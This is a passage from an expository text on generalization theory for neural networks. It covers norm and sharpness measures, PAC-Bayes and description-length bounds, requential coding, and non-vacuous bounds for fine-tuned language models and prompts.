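In a separate experiment with Adam, changing the learning rate by a factor of ten reversed the path norm's response to wrong labels. The path norm had been one of the better measures in Jiang and colleagues' study, but its score of only 0.05 for changes in learning rate had already suggested that it might be unreliable when the learning rate varies.

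The path norm can keep changing after a network has fitted all its training labels. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, it rose about a hundredfold during training and was still rising after the network had fitted the labels, whereas with SGD it slowly fell. This may be partly because many weights can grow without changing the predictions in networks with normalisation layers. Zhang and Louis proved that two different schedules of learning rate and weight decay can produce identical predictions at every step, even though measures based on the size of the weights differ by orders of magnitude.

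A standard PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to the training settings, but it gave almost the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the networks made far more errors on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

Zhang and Louis had better results with a bound that Valle-Pérez and Louis developed, which is higher when a network with random weights is less likely to fit the training labels. It put the three data sets in the right order, roughly matched how quickly the error fell with more data, and rose steadily with the share of wrong labels. In more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures, Valle-Pérez and Louis found that it also reflected differences between architectures, such as the type of pooling. It cannot reflect the choice of optimiser, because it does not involve training. The approximation used to calculate it also leaves out the effects of width and of the features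 that a network learns. Louis is an author of both papers, so an independent test would be valuable.

### When the test images change

All the tests so far used new data from the same distribution as the training data. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, computed measures from clean CIFAR-10 images and checked whether the measures predicted the gap on corrupted or slightly perturbed versions of the test images. They used three convolutional architectures. Besides the usual measures, they tested calibration, which compares a network's confidence with its accuracy, and information criteria such as AIC.

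Measures that predicted the gap well on clean images did not reliably predict it on altered images. Some that were only weakly related to the clean gap were more informative there. For picking a single network, sharpness and the sensitivity of the loss to small changes in the input were among the best individual measures, but the differences between families of measures were small and varied with the architecture. The main comparison included only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, a threshold the researchers had not fixed in advance. They selected networks for a small gap, which does not guarantee high accuracy.

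### Which measures remain useful

VC dimension, class-wide Rademacher complexity and the usual norm bounds give no practically useful guarantee for a single trained network at this scale. A held-out set is the simplest alternative, and some PAC-Bayes and compression bounds also give informative values.

Sharpness relative to weight size has the best record of the measures compared here for choosing among trained networks. A validation set measures the error directly, so sharpness is worth trying mainly when labelled data are too scarce to hold any out. Even then, one should first check it on similar networks and on the same kind of change, because measures with good average scores have failed completely in some cases.

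Most measures correctly predict the direction of the effect of more data, but norms measured after training can predict the wrong direction. The random-weights bound also gives a reasonable estimate of how fast the error falls as data is added.

Choosing a restriction before training is harder. Parameter counts and VC dimension wrongly predicted the direction of depth's effect on the gap, and sharpness and the norm measures can only be computed for a trained network. Of the measures tested here, the random-weights bound is the most promising for comparing architectures before training, but it cannot predict whether a narrower network or a different optimiser would do better.

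## Can a preference among models do the work of a hard restriction?

VC dimension and Rademacher complexity describe a whole class, so they give the same bound for a network that has learned a simple rule and for one that has memorised random labels. Other bounds keep the large class but use a ranking of its functions, fixed before anyone sees the data, and give tighter guarantees for functions ranked higher.

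### A separate tolerance for each function

The finite-class proof allowed every function the same distance t between risk and empirical risk. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a short proof that varies the distance. Choose a prior P in advance, meaning a weight P(h) for each function in a finite or countable class, with weights that add up to at most 1. For a fixed h, Hoeffding's inequality says that R(h) exceeds R_emp(h) by t or more with probability at most exp(−2Nt²). Now pick a tolerance t(h) for each function so that this probability equals delta·P(h). By the union bound, the probability that any function exceeds its own tolerance is at most delta. Solving for t(h) gives, for every h at once,

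R(h) ≤ R_emp(h) + sqrt((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/delta)) / (2N))

So ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|H|. A hard restriction to H' is the special case in which P(h) is 1/|H'| for every function in H' and zero for the rest. Functions in H' then have a penalty of ln|H'|, the same as for any finite class of that size, and the others have no guarantee. Structural risk minimisation applied the same idea to whole classes instead of single functions.

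Suppose N = 10,000, delta = 0.05, H has 2^2000 functions and H' has 2^100.

| Prior | Penalty for a function in H' | Penalty for a function outside H' |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform on H' (hard restriction) | 0.060 | No guarantee |
| Uniform on H (no restriction) | 0.264 | 0.264 |
| Half the weight on each | 0.060 | 0.264 |

The mixed prior is almost as good as the better of the two uniform priors in each column. It gives every function at least half the weight that either uniform prior gives it, so ln(1/P(h)) rises by at most ln 2, or one bit.

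A preference can't give a better bound than the right restriction would, though. At most 1/p functions can have a prior weight of p or more, so restricting the class to those functions in advance would give a bound at least as good for any function of weight p. The advantage of a preference is that nobody has to know beforehand which restriction will be right.

### Spreading the choice over many functions

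PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to a learner that returns a distribution Q over functions and draws one at random for each prediction. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, quote a standard form, which holds for every Q at once:

average risk under Q ≤ average empirical risk under Q + sqrt((KL(Q‖P) + ln(N/delta)) / (2N))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over draws of h from Q. If Q puts all its weight on one function h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)) and we nearly recover the previous bound. If Q is uniform over K functions that each have prior weight p, the divergence is ln(1/p) − ln K, which is ln K less than if Q put all its weight on one of them.

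In the example, suppose 2^50 of the 2^100 functions in H' fit the data about equally well. Spreading Q over them halves the description from 100 bits to 50 and lowers the penalty from 0.060 to 0.048. This may help explain why sharpness did comparatively well at ranking trained networks. If many nearby settings of the weights fit equally well, Q can cover them all with little increase in training error.

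A single deterministic model can get a similar saving if several versions of it behave identically. Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, add up the prior weights of all implementations that have the same loss on every input. In one test, they ran every 3 × 3 matrix of binary or ternary weights at two levels of numerical precision. Pooling the prior weights reduced the penalty for one behaviour from 10 bits to 8.4 in the binary case, and from 15.3 to 11.9 in the ternary case. Nobody can check every input to a large model, so agreement found on a sample needs confirmation on fresh data, and the saving has to exceed the penalty for that check.

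### Short descriptions

A convenient prior comes from a code, meaning a fixed rule that turns strings of bits into functions. If no codeword is the beginning of another, the weights 2^(−L(h)) add up to at most 1, where L(h) is the length of h's codeword in bits. With this prior,

R(h) ≤ R_emp(h) + sqrt((L(h)·ln 2 + ln(1/delta)) / (2N))

A model that fits the training data and compresses to few bits therefore has low risk. Wilson's recipe is to train a model by any method, note its training error, compress it, and put the file size into the formula, plus a small allowance for marking where the file ends. The bound is valid even if the training algorithm does not favor short files or the data do not come from a simple rule, though in either case it is loose.

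The example network from the section on capacity measures has about a million weights and 50,000 training examples. For a penalty of 0.5, the network would have to compress to about 36,000 bits, or one bit for every 28 weights. For a penalty of 0.1, it would have to compress to about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes.

The formula also passes the random-label test that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail. Suppose coin tosses decide N two-class labels. Fewer than 2^(N−9) functions have codewords shorter than N − 9 bits, and each matches all the labels with probability 2^(−N). The chance that any of them fits is below one in 500, so a function that fits all the labels almost certainly needs about N bits. Its penalty is then about sqrt(ln 2/2), or 0.59, which correctly exceeds its true risk of 0.5. The same network trained on true labels may compress much further.

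### Wilson's case for soft preferences

Wilson argues that hard restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. Real data rarely obey a restriction exactly, so a better policy is to allow every function and prefer simple ones. The running example is a polynomial of high order with a penalty on its coefficients of

γ·w_1² + γ²·w_2² + γ³·w_3² + …

where γ is greater than 1. High powers are expensive, so the fit uses them only when the data demand it.

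Wilson compared a 2nd-order polynomial, an ordinary 15th-order polynomial, and a 15th-order polynomial with this kind of penalty. The test used three regression problems of different complexity and a range of training set sizes, with 100 fits for each setting. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the other two on every problem at every size.

Three one-dimensional problems are a small test, and the penalty suited them. A penalty that treats all coefficients alike can behave quite differently. In a textbook, Christopher Bishop found that Bayesian model selection favours polynomials of intermediate order. Wilson attributes this to a prior with the same spread for every coefficient. With a prior that shrinks the higher orders more, the same method could have favoured an arbitrarily high order.

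We can check the general claim on the earlier regression example with 50 features, 40 of them weak. The weak features have squared weights that sum to b² = 0.1, and the noise variance σ² is 1. Leaving them out adds b² to the risk. Keeping them adds about V = 40σ²/N on large samples. A soft preference multiplies the 40 fitted weights by some s between 0 and 1, which adds

(1 − s)²·b² + s²·V

The two hard choices are s = 0, which leaves the features out and adds b² to the risk, and s = 1, which keeps them and adds V. The best value, s = b²/(b² + V), adds b²V/(b² + V), which is lower than both. At N = 400, either hard choice adds 0.10 and the best s adds 0.05. At N = 10,000, leaving the features out still adds 0.10, while keeping them adds 0.0040 and shrinking them adds 0.0038.

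So the soft preference is most useful near the break-even point, where it is hardest to know whether to restrict. A suitable s depends on the unknown b², so it has to be chosen using the data or prior knowledge. If the restriction is exactly true, b² is zero and the best s is also zero, which gives the hard restriction.

The same pattern appears with symmetries. Wilson cites residual pathway priors, a 2021 method by Marc Finzi and colleagues. It gives a network both a symmetric path and an unrestricted one, and favours the symmetric path. On molecules, where rotation symmetry holds, the method often did as well as a strictly symmetric network. It did much better where the symmetry was approximate or absent, which fits the experiments with imperfect symmetries described earlier.

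### Double descent as a growing preference

Wilson explains double descent by the idea that a larger network can have a stronger preference for simple functions, even though its class is larger. Up to the interpolation threshold, extra parameters mainly improve the fit, and the data determine more and more of them. Beyond the threshold, many settings of the weights fit perfectly, so the training loss no longer distinguishes between them. Flat solutions, where moving the weights in many directions hardly changes the loss, take up a growing share of weight space as parameters are added, so training is more likely to find one.

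To measure this, Wilson uses the effective dimensionality, which counts the directions that the data pin down:

λ_1/(λ_1 + α) + λ_2/(λ_2 + α) + …

Each λ is the curvature of the loss in one direction, and α is a constant that sets the scale. With α = 1, curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01 count as 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 of a dimension, or 1.5 in total. In both a linear model and an 18-layer image network trained on CIFAR-100, the effective dimensionality rose up to the threshold and then fell along with the test error.

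Some evidence suggests that this preference does not depend on the usual training method. In a 2022 study cited by Wilson, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues drew weights at random until a network fit the training data. These networks had test errors competitive with those of networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. That is hard to explain unless most of the weight settings that fit the training data also predict well.

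The account is still incomplete. Effective dimensionality is not a bound, and it can change when we rescale the weights without changing the function. Wilson also calls it an open question why larger networks seem biased toward more compressible solutions. The answer is clearer in least squares, where the preference is for a small norm and adding features never raises the smallest norm among solutions that fit the data.

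### Bounds measured on real networks

PAC-Bayes theory dates from the 1990s, but the first informative bound for a neural network with many more weights than examples came in 2017. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained it by adjusting the distribution Q to make the bound itself small. According to Wilson, their bound was informative for networks trained on the true labels of MNIST but vacuous for networks trained on noisy labels.

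In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues showed with 95% confidence that a model with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. They confined training to a low-dimensional subspace of the weights and then quantised the result, rounding it to a few allowed values.

Language models needed a different formula, because their loss has no upper limit and neighbouring tokens are not independent. Marc Finzi and colleagues proved one in 2025, and Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, restate it. Let D be the number of training tokens, V the size of the vocabulary, and c roughly L·ln 2/D, the length of the model's code per training token. The average loss on new tokens is then at most

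training loss + c·ln V + (Σ + sqrt(2))·sqrt(c)

where Σ depends on how much the loss varies between tokens. The guarantee applies to a slightly smoothed model, which mixes in a small share of uniform guessing so that no token has a probability near zero.

Finzi and colleagues shortened the code by quantising each weight to 4 bits. Developers who want the most from a fixed computing budget often use about 20 training tokens per weight, and at that ratio c is 4·ln 2/20 = 0.139. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the penalty is at least 2.0 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). That is informative, since uniform guessing has a loss of 10.8 nats. But scaling up at this ratio can't improve c, because the code grows in proportion to the data.

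### How requential coding avoids paying per weight

One can also describe a model by how to train it instead of listing its weights. In the older method of prequential coding, the sender transmits the training data, and a receiver who knows the initial weights and the training procedure reruns the training to get the same model. The partly trained model helps compress each new batch, but the code still records every unpredictable detail of the text, including details the model never learns. In tests by Qiu and colleagues on models with 100 million weights, the prequential code was longer than a list of the weights at 32 bits each.

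Requential coding replaces the real data with data that the model generates itself. It uses two models, a teacher that trains on real text and a student that ends up as the compressed model. At each step:

1. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches, using a random number generator whose seed the receiver also knows.
2. The teacher accepts one candidate, by a rule that makes the accepted batch look like a random sample from the teacher.
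3. The sender records the candidate's number.
4. The student trains on the accepted batch.

The receiver has the same student and seed, so it can use the number to regenerate the batch and repeat the training step. Recording the number takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits. If the two models agree exactly, the first candidate is accepted and the number takes only a few bits. If they differ by 1,000 bits on a batch, it takes at most about 1,025 bits on average. The total length therefore depends on how much the teacher has to correct the student, and the number of weights does not appear in it.

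Qiu and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same 2 billion tokens. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the certified loss per character fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the model grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. With 20 tokens per weight, the code took about one bit per weight, and less as the models grew. At exactly one bit, c·ln V + sqrt(2c) is 0.64 nats for the larger vocabulary, compared with 2.0 at four bits. If the trend continues, the certified gap will approach zero as models and their data grow together.

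Larger models also needed fewer bits to reach a given loss, as did ensembles of up to eight models. This is the opposite of what one would expect from counting parameters, but it does not prove that the shortest possible description gets shorter as models grow, because any code gives only an upper limit on that length. Qiu and colleagues point out that coding a larger model also uses more computation. Smaller models might compress further with the same amount of computation.

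Nobody sends models this way, because finding the right candidate for a 1,000-bit difference would mean searching about 2^1000 batches. Qiu and colleagues instead measure the length by sampling directly from the teacher and adding up the divergences. The guarantee still holds, because it requires only that a code of that length exists.

### Hard restriction returns in fine-tuning

When developers fine-tune a model, the starting weights are already fixed, so the code only has to describe the change. The tightest results are for methods that severely limit that change.

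Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied training in which a program checks each answer and rewards correct ones. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion weights, and trained a teacher with ordinary LoRA at rank 64. They then trained a student to imitate the teacher while adjusting only 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the network, 3,984 in all, and rounded each to one of five values.

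With probability at least 1 − delta, the student's accuracy on new problems is at least its measured accuracy minus

(1 + 1/sqrt(n))·sqrt((L·ln 2 + 2·ln L + ln(3/delta)) / (2N)) + sqrt(ln(3/delta) / (2M))

The student's answers are partly random, so each problem's accuracy is an average over n = 64 answers, measured on M = 4,096 of the N training problems. Putting the reported code lengths into the formula with delta = 0.05 gives the last column.

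| Task | Training problems | Code length (bits) | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 0.109 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 0.077 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 0.083 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 0.060 |

The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the original model's accuracy, so the model had learned something that carries over to new problems from the same source. Ordinary LoRA on the same model gave vacuous bounds even at rank 1. Training the 3,984 numbers directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 15% on average. The large class therefore helped to find a good solution that could be certified in the small class.

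The prior must not depend on the sample, and here the prior includes the original model. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) state this condition explicitly in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. The problem sets in the table draw on public collections, several of them older than Qwen3.5-4B. If the model's developers had trained it on some of the same problems, the guarantee would not strictly hold.

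Lamb and colleagues certify judges, language models that decide whether another model's output is safe. Their most compact update to an eight-billion-weight judge has a single two-bit number in each of 32 layers, or 64 bits. A separate 16-bit scale for each layer would add 512 bits, so they use one scale for the whole network, which cuts the total from 576 bits to 80. With 10,000 examples, the simple description-length penalty would fall from 0.14 to 0.05. Across five judges and four benchmarks, the bound's tightness depended more on the update's complexity than on the model's size. Coarser rounding eventually stops helping, because the error it adds outweighs the benefit of a shorter code.

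Searching for a good prompt while leaving the weights fixed is an even more restricted way to adapt a model. The space of prompts is discrete, and a second language model can supply the prior, giving natural-sounding prompts higher probability. In 2023, Victor Akinwande and colleagues used this approach on large data sets and got bounds within a few percentage points of the test error.

Madras and colleagues tested a language model's prior over prompts on hate speech recognition, with only 150 to 300 examples. They made the prior more specific by first telling the language model what the prompt was for.

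| Search aimed at | Prior | ln(1/P) of the chosen prompt | Training error | Test error | Bound (90% confidence) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Told the task | 83.3 | 0.087 | 0.141 | 1.63 |
| Lowest bound | Not told the task | 44.5 | 0.133 | 0.149 | 0.88 |
| Lowest bound | Told the task | 17.4 | 0.131 | 0.112 | 0.47 |

The prompt in the last row was "Is this hate speech?". Searching for accuracy alone produced a prompt of more than 25 words, which had the lowest training error but a higher test error than the short prompt. This is consistent with overfitting, but the confidence intervals for the test errors overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

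### Which model does the bound describe?

Many of these results certify a substitute for the model that people would want to use. Lotfi and colleagues certified a network confined to a subspace, Qiu and colleagues certified the student rather than the teacher, and Zhu and colleagues certified a student that kept 84% to 97% of its teacher's accuracy. Wilson replies that networks trained in a subspace often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that some recent bounds for language models do not rely on such compression. This defence is fair when the substitute is good enough to deploy. Otherwise we need to know how much the two models differ, which Bazinet and colleagues estimate from unlabelled data.

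Zhang and Louis raise a more serious objection to the 2022 bounds of Lotfi and colleagues, which is that a tight bound need not explain why a network generalises. They split the bound into the quantised network's training error and a divergence term, and trained on samples of different sizes from CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The training error was large and grew with the sample until it tracked the test error, while the divergence term stayed almost flat on both data sets. Most of the bound's accuracy therefore came from the training error of a network that could no longer fit its training data.

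The bound remains valid despite this objection. We would expect a nearly constant divergence from a fixed, small class, and the penalty still shrinks as 1/sqrt(N). But the objection means that the bound explains the compressed network's small gap in the classical way, through a hard restriction. The bound does not explain why the original network, which can fit every training label, also predicts well.

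This objection applies less to requential coding, because its code length depends on the data. Qiu and colleagues trained models on 5 billion tokens each of random strings, repeating strings, images and text. The code was short for both kinds of artificial string, longer for images and longest for text. When they instead trained on the same 100 million tokens many times, the code kept growing, and the bound was best after about one pass, as the model began to memorise.

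A held-out test set gives a simpler guarantee than any of these bounds. If Zhu and colleagues had measured accuracy on 4,096 fresh problems instead of training problems, Hoeffding's inequality would have given a penalty of 0.019 for any model, including the uncompressed teacher. A description-length bound is worth the extra work when labelled data are too scarce to hold any out, or when the aim is to learn which property of a model keeps its gap small.
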